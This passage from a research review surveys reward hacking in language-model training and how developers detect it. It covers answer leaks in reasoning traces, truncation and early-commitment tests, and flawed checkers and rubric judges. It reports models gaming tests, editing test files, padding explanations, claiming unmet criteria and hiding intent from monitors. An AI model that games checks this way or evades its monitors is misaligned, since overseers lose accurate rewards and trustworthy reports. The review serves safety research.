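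The gate suits hints and openings, which are supposed to leave work for the reader. It would be a poor test of a complete reasoning trace, because a genuine derivation would fail it just as a leak would. In a very similar test for sufficiency, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues counted a trace as good if it gave away the deleted answer.

### Keeping only outputs that pass

Many developers filter outputs by their results without examining the reasoning. Lee and colleagues' harmful traces all ended in the correct answer, so such a filter would have kept every one. Two experiments on models that game the tests for computer programs show other ways these filters fail. Neither experiment concerns leaked answers, so their hack rates are weak evidence of how often models leak.

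In the first study, from 2025, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. The prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one, and the model wrote one in 28% of its outputs. The researchers kept only the outputs with honest code, checking them with a judge model and by hand. They trained the model on these outputs but removed the encouragement from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model gamed the tests more often than it had before training, and nearly as often as a model trained in the normal way on only gamed outputs. When the researchers trained on honest outputs and left the prompt unchanged, gaming became less common.

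The proposed explanation is that the code was honest but the reasoning still reflected the original prompt, so training reinforced reasoning about the tests along with the honest code. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. Training other OpenAI models on the same outputs also led to more gaming than training with the unchanged prompt did, though two models that had gamed the tests heavily from the start still improved. The researchers did not train on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested the explanation directly, and their training set had only 146 examples.

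Developers who use answer-conditioned traces make the same kind of change to the prompt when they remove the answer before training. A habit that made sense when the prompt included the answer, such as committing to a number early, can likewise remain in the traces after filtering.

The second experiment is about a filter that lets a few bad examples through. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number game into a programming task with two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a space for the solution, and the other contains the test. A model can edit both, so it can earn the reward by finding a valid expression, changing the target to an easier one, or rewriting the test so it always passes. The researchers could measure cheating exactly by checking each solution against the original problem.

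OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 16,000 solutions, and a filter kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, the model had cheated the test. The filter could not remove them because it relied on that same test.

Khalifa and colleagues first put eight models through reinforcement learning without showing them these solutions, and only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others to imitate the 15,599 solutions before reinforcement learning. Cheating started near zero, but it exceeded 96% in the final evaluation of the two worst-affected models, both from the Qwen family. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero despite training on the same data. In three smaller models, cheating began earlier when the researchers raised the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% without changing the size of the training set.

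In the most useful comparison, the researchers removed every cheating example before the imitation stage. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other defence they tried. Nearly all of this model's cheating therefore depended on the 1.2% of examples that cheated. The result also covers a case that Moya and colleagues did not test, because their language-model experiments began with hacks already in the majority.

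### Forcing an early answer

Behavioural tests don't depend on how a trace is worded. Wang and colleagues call theirs TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. They start from the idea that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the problem. A model that is copying should therefore be able to earn the reward long before its written reasoning is complete. The test has four steps:

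1. Cut the finished trace at successive points along its length.
2. After each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Sample several answers (five for mathematics) and record the share that earns the reward.
4. Plot this share against the percentage of the trace that the model had available, and measure the area under the curve.

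The following numbers, invented for the pencil problem, show how the area separates two traces with the same final answer:

| Trace | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derives 69 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Copies 69 from the prompt and then justifies it | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the same model's average before reinforcement learning. Developers therefore don't need labelled examples of hacking, but they need a reference answer or a checker to calculate the reward.

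In one trace from the study, the model has to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube. It reaches a wrong intermediate result, appears to correct itself, and ends with 24, the number planted in the prompt. When the researchers cut the trace early and forced an answer, the model already gave 24, even though the full trace looks like careful work to a reader.

Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes, two in mathematics and two in programming. The mathematics loopholes were the disguised problem ID described earlier and a checker that accepted any negative number. The programming loopholes were a correct solution placed in the prompt with an instruction not to use it, and a checker that accepted any program containing the word "else". The researchers identified the hacks by replacing the hint with a wrong one, or the faulty checker with a correct one, and seeing which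 responses then failed.

TRACE was compared with monitors that read the traces. The monitors were Qwen models, with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming. F1, the score used for both methods, combines the share of hacks that a test catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect test scores 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints in every prompt, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter of the training problems contained a hint.

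The monitors had particular trouble with the checker that accepted negative numbers, because a model could reason normally and add a minus sign at the end. In one example, the model calculated 115,200 and then answered −115,200. TRACE detects this because the model also gives negative answers when it is forced to answer early, and those earn the reward too.

Monitors did better when the model had to do some work to use the hint. If the prompt gave 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to write out the calculation, and the largest monitor could detect it. This is a good reason to use both kinds of test, since monitors can catch a complicated exploit from its written steps, while TRACE is better suited to exploits that need no steps. Relying on ever larger monitors looks less promising, because the 72-billion-parameter monitor was only slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, and both were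 worse at detecting stronger models' hacks.

Wang and colleagues also propose TRACE as a way to discover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it correctly identified the problem IDs. But they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. A fairer test would leave this information out.

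### When the answer stays in view

If the prompt openly gives the answer, a model can answer early regardless of what its trace contains. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts TRACE in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*. They had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model explain 1,000 GSM8K problems, once with only the question and once also with an answer key. With the key, the model had to write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem.

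The researchers cut each explanation at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and made the model answer once at each point, so the largest possible area was 0.9. Without the key, the median area was 0.375, which is the score when the model first answers correctly at the 75% mark and does so again at 100%. With the key, the median was 0.900. The explanations contributed almost nothing to this higher score, because the model answered 998 of the 1,000 problems correctly with the key and no explanation.

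Shen and colleagues then removed the key from the prompt and retested the explanations that had been written with it. The median area fell back to 0.375. Given the first 10% of these explanations, the model answered 12.6% of the problems correctly, down from 99.7% with the key in the prompt. Explanations written without a key gave almost the same result, 11.3%. The early answers had therefore come from the prompt and not from the explanation.

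The key still influenced what the model wrote. Accuracy fell from 78.2% when the model saw only the question to 61.3% when the researchers added a key that was too high by one. Of the 387 incorrect responses, 272 ended with the false number.

So a developer has to decide what the test is for. If the answer stays visible during the test, TRACE will flag nearly every answer-conditioned trace, including the kinds that Lee and colleagues found almost harmless. With the answer hidden, TRACE can detect text that gives it away early, but will miss a trace that works backwards from a known answer and states it only at the end.

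The hints in Wang and colleagues' experiments also stayed in the prompt during the test. This matters less for a problem ID, because a model that hasn't learned what the ID means can't use it, even when forced to answer early. Any competent model can use a number labelled as the answer key. Shen and colleagues tested only one small model on easy problems, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the answer needs to be hidden whichever model is tested.

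### Measuring early commitment

TRACE can't be used when nobody has a reference answer or a checker. Zhang and colleagues, who distinguished hidden hints from open ones, instead measure how firmly a model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. They call the warning sign *premature answer commitment*. After each step of the trace, their program makes the model start its answer and records the probability, p, of every possible first token. The confidence score is:

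confidence = sum over all tokens of p × log p

This is the negative of *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 0 if the model gives all the probability to one first token, about −0.33 if it gives one token 90% and another 10%, and about −1.39 if it divides the probability equally among four. As in TRACE, the area under the curve summarises the whole trace, and a large area means the model settled on an answer early.

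More obvious measures of confidence were less dependable. The probability of the reference answer scored 0.947 at detecting hidden hints in mathematics, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it scored 0.100 with a checker that wrongly accepted every multiple of 5, because the model was settling early on a different answer. Asking the model whether its answer would pass was also unreliable, since in most of the tests models reported less confidence when they had taken a shortcut.

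Zhang and colleagues compared their method with TRACE and with GPT-4o as a monitor. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Task and loophole | GPT-4o monitor | TRACE | Early commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, open hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, flawed checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, open hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
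| Code, hidden hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, flawed checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Both behavioural tests clearly beat the monitor on hidden hints and flawed checkers. They were much weaker on open hints, such as the one attributed to a Stanford professor. For code with an open hint, all three methods were close to useless, since a test that flagged every trace would score 0.67 if half of the traces were shortcuts.

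The commitment test is about 15 times faster than TRACE because it reads one set of probabilities at each step instead of sampling several answers. Both behavioural tests use thresholds chosen with examples already labelled as shortcuts or honest reasoning. A developer who suspects an unknown loophole wouldn't have these labels and might get worse results.

Checking only the first token also causes errors. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, certainty that the answer begins with 1 looks the same as certainty that it is 137. The test may flag a model that has honestly worked out the rough size of an answer but not its exact value.

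Zhang and colleagues also passed their results to reward models and found that two leading ones often accepted plausible responses that depended on a hidden hint. When suspicious responses included a warning that the text probably didn't match how the model had made its decision, the reward models accepted a larger share of honest responses. A plain warning worked better than one that gave a numerical probability.

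### Early answers without a leak

An early answer shows that the model needed little of its written reasoning, but the reason may be that the problem was easy. Without a key, Shen and colleagues' model solved 11.6% of the GSM8K problems with no explanation. If it writes a full explanation for one of these problems, TRACE will give that trace a high score, although nothing has leaked.

Ordinary training can have the same effect on harder problems. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' model learned to solve puzzles internally, with no hint present and a sound checker. TRACE would probably still flag most of its correct answers to those puzzles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any task that a model can solve without reasoning or guess from a few options. They also saw models rely less on their reasoning traces when trained on multiple-choice questions.

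Long traces cause further false alarms. Suppose a model completes an honest derivation after 200 tokens and can't answer correctly before that. If the trace ends at 250 tokens, the model fails for the first 80% of it, and the area is about 0.2. If the model keeps rechecking its work until 1,000 tokens, it fails for only the first 20%, and the area rises to about 0.8, even though it found the answer in the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model's scores rise on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold accordingly, but they did not test this.

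The threshold has the opposite weakness if the model already used hints before reinforcement learning. The model's average score would then start high, and later hacks would be less likely to exceed it.

False alarms matter most when leaks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rollouts contain leaks, and a test catches 90% of the leaks but also flags 10% of the honest rollouts. It will flag 45 leaks and 95 honest rollouts, so about two thirds of its flags will be wrong. If half of the rollouts contained leaks, 90% of the same test's flags would be correct. A high F1 score on a test set with many leaks is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform early in training, when there may be few.

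### Changing the answer

Changing the answer is a more direct way to test whether a trace depends on it. Wang and colleagues did this with wrong hints to label their examples, and Shen and colleagues did it with wrong keys. Developers who show the trace writer a reference answer can easily do the same, because they know where it is in the prompt. They can replace 69 with 70 in the pencil problem and ask for a new trace. If the new trace arrives at 70, the writer is following the supplied answer and not the arithmetic. This test takes one extra rollout per problem and doesn't require a judge.

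Zhang and colleagues identified shortcuts that relied on hints by removing the leaked answer. Replacing it with a wrong answer is a stricter test. A model that copies the answer to a problem it could have solved will still be right without it, so a removal test counts its trace as honest. A wrong answer is more likely to expose the copying, because the model may repeat it.

The swap doesn't work for memorised answers or unnoticed hints, because there is no known key to replace. A correct answer despite a wrong key also doesn't prove that the original trace was honest. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 61.3% of the responses were correct although the key was wrong. On problems this easy, the model may have noticed that the key was wrong and solved the problem itself, which it didn't need to do when the key was right.

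## What happens when training pushes against the checker

A check can work well on a fixed set of traces and fail once a model earns reward for passing it. TRACE tested its method on models that gained nothing by lowering their TRACE scores, and human reviewers checked only 20 of the verdicts from H²R's judge. Once flagged traces lose reward, a test that catches 90% of leaks at the start could catch far fewer later.

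Researchers disagree about whether to take this risk. Ren and colleagues want training to "penalize the process, not only the outcome", though they haven't tested the proposal. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues argue against applying strong training pressure to reasoning traces. They found that such pressure can lead a model to hide its intent while it continues to hack. Developers could then lose an effective way to detect hacks. In the paper's tests, a monitor that read a model's traces and actions caught 95% of the instances of two known hacks, while one that read only the actions caught 60%.

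### An exact checker and seven flawed ones

A rising reward can mean better reasoning or better hacking, and it is usually impossible to tell which because nobody can measure the true quality of every trace. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can measure it. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. The model explains each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the program can check them all and identify exactly which features determine each decision.

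The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that are necessary, with recall, the share of necessary features that are cited. Suppose three features decide a case. An explanation that cites only those three gets a score of 1. If it also cites five others, recall is still full but precision falls to 3/8, so the score is 0.55.

The researchers then built seven flawed checkers. One tests only *sufficiency*, meaning whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It gives both explanations full marks, because a sufficient set remains sufficient when irrelevant features are added. A likelihood reward has a similar weakness when a trace just states the answer.

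Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker. The exact program also scored every rollout, but those scores affected training only in the runs that used the exact reward. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 cases from rules it never trained on.

| Checker used as the reward | How often it preferred the worse explanation, before training | True score after training (each run) |
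| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from an outdated copy of the rules | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model lists the cited features | 9% | 0.865 |
| Tests recall only | 13% | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Tests sufficiency only | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Tests the decision only | 50% | 0.714 |

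(The language model's 9% comes from a separate test on the training rules.)

Training with the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to cite needless features, which the checker did not penalize. The average number of features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training, but the explanations shrank from 65 words to 57, so a developer watching for long outputs would have missed this. The recall-only checker does not penalize needless features either, and it failed in the same way, with a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

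With the decision-only checker, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, because every rollout in the group contained the right decision and earned the same reward.

Random errors seem to have done more harm than Arunkumar and colleagues suggest when they describe such errors as merely diluting the training signal. When the checker misread 15% of features, the true score ended below its starting point, about as low as with the sufficiency checker. But the noisy checker gave scores even lower than the true ones, so a developer would have known that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency checker gave near-perfect scores.

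The damage from a checker, compared with the exact reward, roughly followed a simple formula:

damage ≈ β × share of wrong preferences × share of steps with a usable signal

The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. The decision-only checker ranked explanations no better than chance, yet it did less damage than the sufficiency checker. The formula helps explain why, since the decision-only checker hardly changed the model.

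In a second implementation, the two constants were only 0.57 and 0.18, so the formula can't predict the size of the damage. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the explanations the researchers tested, including adapter type and numerical precision, accounted for the difference.

The padding also carried over to real access policies outside the model's training data. The model trained for sufficiency cited nearly every feature in those policies, yet had the highest exact score of any version, 0.779, because citing too many features barely lowered the score. Developers who reduce even an exact measurement to one number can therefore miss a hack.

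### Judges that accept claims as evidence

The language model in that experiment did no measurable harm in its one run, but its task was narrow. A rubric judge has much more room for error because it has to decide whether a long answer meets a list of written criteria.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, set the reward in some runs, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, set it in others. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers but did not affect training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

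Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and measured how much of that credit all three panel members rejected:

| Judge setting the reward | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving. Each setting had only one training run, but models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also learned to exploit the weak judge on medical questions.

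About a third of the undeserved credits came from the judge treating something implied as if the answer had stated it. Such a judge could also accept an unsupported answer as a derivation, because it can supply the missing steps itself. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model had to propose research ideas, and its judge could see the abstract of the real paper. The model learned to write placeholders such as "your detailed explanation here". The judge filled in the idea from the abstract and gave full reward, much as NOVER's verifier finished calculations for its model. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data) and was close to 1.0 by the eleventh. The developers found the fault by reading outputs that had earned full reward, then changed the judge.

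A better judge doesn't correct a bad rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should include, so the model gained more by adding material than by avoiding errors. A rubric for reasoning that lists the steps a trace should mention would create the same incentive.

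Grading each step separately can also encourage padding. *ScalePRM* (2025) tried a reward that weighted the average step grade at 40% and a verdict on the whole solution at 60%. The number of steps rose steadily during training, along with the reward, as one would expect from an average. A different formula, with no penalty related to the number of steps, reduced solutions to a single step. When the developers dropped their rules about the format of the final answer, two of the graders were giving a perfect average reward within 50 to 100 training steps.

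### When a model claims to have met the criteria

Wang, Shi and colleagues found in *OPD Before RL* (2026) that a model's earlier training can determine whether it exploits a judge. They compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning with rubrics. In one, the model imitated complete answers written by a teacher that had the rubric. In the other, it learned by *on-policy distillation*, which is like the self-distillation described earlier, but with a separate, larger model as the teacher. Both models then trained with the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

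On a set of science questions, the model that had imitated the teacher increasingly wrote that it had met the criteria when it had not. For a task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that a full derivation was present, described the response's length and clear labelling, and added that the response "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this response 1.000 and gave 0.648 to the other model's response, which contained actual formulas.

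After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses and 1.7% of the second's. The researchers had the same judge grade the flagged responses again, this time with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone:

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Original score | Score after regrading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
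| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The judge could therefore detect the problem, but only when its instructions described it. The regrading shows that much of the first model's reward was undeserved. It does not show that the stricter instruction would have worked during training, when the model could have adapted to it.

Imitation doesn't always end this badly. In the paper's main comparison, which used a different judge that had to quote supporting text before giving credit for content, the larger imitation-trained model scored 0.815 on the same set of science questions and its counterpart scored 0.829. The fault also contrasts with Yang and colleagues' results, where self-distillation was the method that caused leaks. But their teacher was given a worked solution, while this one was given only a list of criteria, so the results needn't conflict.

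### Why models exploit some flaws and not others

More accurate judges may help. In *RLSR* (2025), models quickly learned to fool small judges but not GPT-4o. However, a judge's accuracy on fixed data doesn't measure how often the model in training will produce the outputs that the judge gets wrong.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, built this into a prediction. They studied 14 kinds of empty response that judges sometimes accept as correct answers, such as a single bracket. For each kind, they calculated its *exposure*, the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step:

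exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × share that the judge accepts

The training used 256 responses per step. If 2% of them are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3.1. If 0.4% are of another kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is about 0.9. The formula predicts that the model will exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge rejects a larger share of it.

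Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 samples were responses that could fool the judges, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The researchers therefore added examples of these responses to the model's earlier training, in amounts unrelated to how easily each kind fooled the judges. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it began with the kind of response it had seen most in that earlier training, but in only 6 did it begin with the kind the judge accepted most often.

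In these runs, a judge's accuracy was a misleading guide to whether models would exploit it. Models exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate judge it was built from (93.3%) in only one of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which GRPO's advantage formula may explain. In a group of eight rollouts, a single rewarded rollout has an advantage of about 2.65, but if six are rewarded, each has an advantage of 0.58. On a hard problem, an undeserved reward is often the only reward in the group, so training strongly reinforces the rollout that earned it.

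This could also explain the results in *OPD Before RL*. A judge with the same flaw graded both models, but one of them may have learned through imitation to write the claims that exploited it. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

A developer with a leak detector could sample traces on hard problems before training and count the leaks that the detector misses. But one audit wouldn't be enough. Lyu and colleagues measured exposure only at the start, and in some runs a second kind of empty response, which the judge accepted more readily, later replaced the first.

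### A checker that closes the loophole

Some checks give a model no reward for taking a particular shortcut, so training does not push it towards that shortcut. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule to separate eastbound trains from westbound ones. A good rule might be that eastbound trains have a red car. A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, which fits every example but doesn't explain what sets those trains apart.

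A checker that tests an answer only on the listed examples accepts both a rule about red cars and a list of names. Helff and colleagues built another checker that first renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but the list of names fails.

Two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, were trained for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the rewards from the two checkers began to diverge around step 250. By the end, its reward was about 3.5 points higher, out of a possible 10, than it would have been with the trains renamed. For the copy trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

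This result supports putting checks into the reward when the check tests what the developer wants. Renaming the trains defeats any answer that lists them, however the model words the list. Macina and colleagues used the same principle when they tested a student on a new problem, where the old answer was useless. But the renaming experiment had only one run per checker, and neither checker would have caught a shortcut that survived renaming. Few tasks also have such a clean test. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem shows whether a method still works, but not whether the model derived the original answer or recalled it.

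Some finished models also take this shortcut. GPT-5 nano took it on 368 of 1,000 tasks, and the much stronger GPT-5 on 4. The older GPT-4o never did, although it solved very few of the harder tasks. Extra reinforcement learning may make the shortcut more common. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 never used it, but Olmo-3.1, which had longer training of the same kind, used it 13 times.

### Monitors as penalties and filters

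A developer who can't repair the checker can use a monitor to flag hacks and change what the model learns from them. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let a program replace the tests meant to check it. Without a defence, the trained model hacked about 79% of the problems in a separate evaluation. The researchers compared penalising flagged rollouts with *screening*, which leaves them out of the update, using three runs per setting.

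With a perfect monitor, hacking fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, penalties worked better. Hacking exceeded 20% in one penalised run, compared with four screened runs. A penalty makes the flagged behaviour less likely, whereas screening ignores it, so under screening, similar behaviour that the monitor misses can keep becoming more common.

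The best practical result came from a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. A penalty based on the probe kept hacking at 0%, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A language-model judge was right only about half the time. Penalties based on its judgments still reduced hacking, but the model being trained learned less about programming.

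These results proved too optimistic. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a similar loophole in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per setting and 400 training steps instead of 200. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions or the model's accuracy collapsed. When they penalised rollouts that an ordinary probe or judge flagged, most runs still ended in hacking. The model's ability to solve the problems honestly ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

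A monitor's accuracy before training was again a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by reversing some of the true labels at random. Simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Their mistakes were random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them, as it can with consistent mistakes.

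In their calculation for the 90% monitor, a program earns 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing the tests. If the monitor cancels the 3 points for nine hacks in ten, a hack earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns about 1.25, even after mistaken penalties. By the same calculation, with a monitor that is right 70% of the time, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. That monitor should therefore fail to deter hacking, so the comparison with real monitors is less favourable to the real ones than it might seem.

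Four judges performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during it. The trained model honestly solved 19.4% of the test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 but made GLM worse.

In three training runs against the Qwen3 judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in those runs, fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. Developers therefore can't assume that a second judge will remain reliable just because they keep it out of the reward.

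Weak or infrequent penalties barely affected hacking. Stronger ones suppressed it better, but they gave the model more reason to learn to avoid detection. At the highest setting, where penalties rose with the monitor's score and carried double weight, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Screening with a probe kept the model from changing its internal activity to escape the probe, but didn't stop all the hacking.

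Even without a monitor, hacking was less common when the training problems were easier. When the model could already solve 49% of them, 60% of runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% when it could solve only 20%. This fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, and the explanation is probably similar, since a hack offers less advantage when the model can already succeed honestly.

Wong and colleagues then tried an improved design on two other tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In medical conversations, the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved probe reduced the rate of hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, and performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced it by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Both lowered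 the rate to that of a model trained without the loophole. In biographies, where the hack was to invent facts, the improved judge reduced the rate by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

The model in these experiments wrote no reasoning trace, so the monitors checked only its answers or internal activity. The results are good evidence about rewards that include a monitor, but they don't settle whether developers should penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

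### Making hacks visible without grading the trace

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tried to improve traces without rewarding or penalising their content. They kept the reward the same and changed how the model learned from it. One of their four methods hides the prompt from the answer during the update, so that the answer has to depend more on the trace. Another, called CoT Gradient, lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.

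They first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. All four methods made the hint's value appear in the trace much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong, so it reduced the model's reliance on hints as well as exposing it.

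The second task was to repair faulty programs. The model could earn the reward by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. With every method, it learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, so none of the methods fixed the hacking. After ordinary training, the model almost never disclosed the trick in its traces. With three of the methods, it disclosed the trick much more often. The fourth method, which left the model's calculations unchanged and blocked only the learning signal between prompt and answer, was no better than ordinary training.

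The effect also carried over to hints the model hadn't seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only in the test. CoT Gradient didn't change the model's accuracy without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as it did after ordinary training. But when it followed a wrong hint, it mentioned the hint in about 90% of its traces. During ordinary training, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed.

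These methods encourage a model that copies a leaked answer to write that answer in its trace. This makes copying easier to catch, because even a simple text search may find it. But it also makes the traces worse as training material, since Lee and colleagues found that an answer stated early did most of the harm.

The results are compatible with the OpenAI study, because Jia and colleagues never rewarded a trace for looking innocent. They also didn't test whether penalising the disclosures would stop them. Baker and colleagues got more capable and better-behaved models from mild pressure on traces, but they warn that it is hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intent. They would accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models to keep traces informative.

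This evidence suggests that checks that rewording can't satisfy, such as the renamed trains, are better suited to the reward, and that monitors that read traces are more useful outside it. Disclosures like those in the program-repair task could then show developers which tests to fix. Baker and colleagues point out that even this may apply a little pressure, because blocking only the hacks that a monitor finds could favour the ones it misses, though they had not seen this happen.
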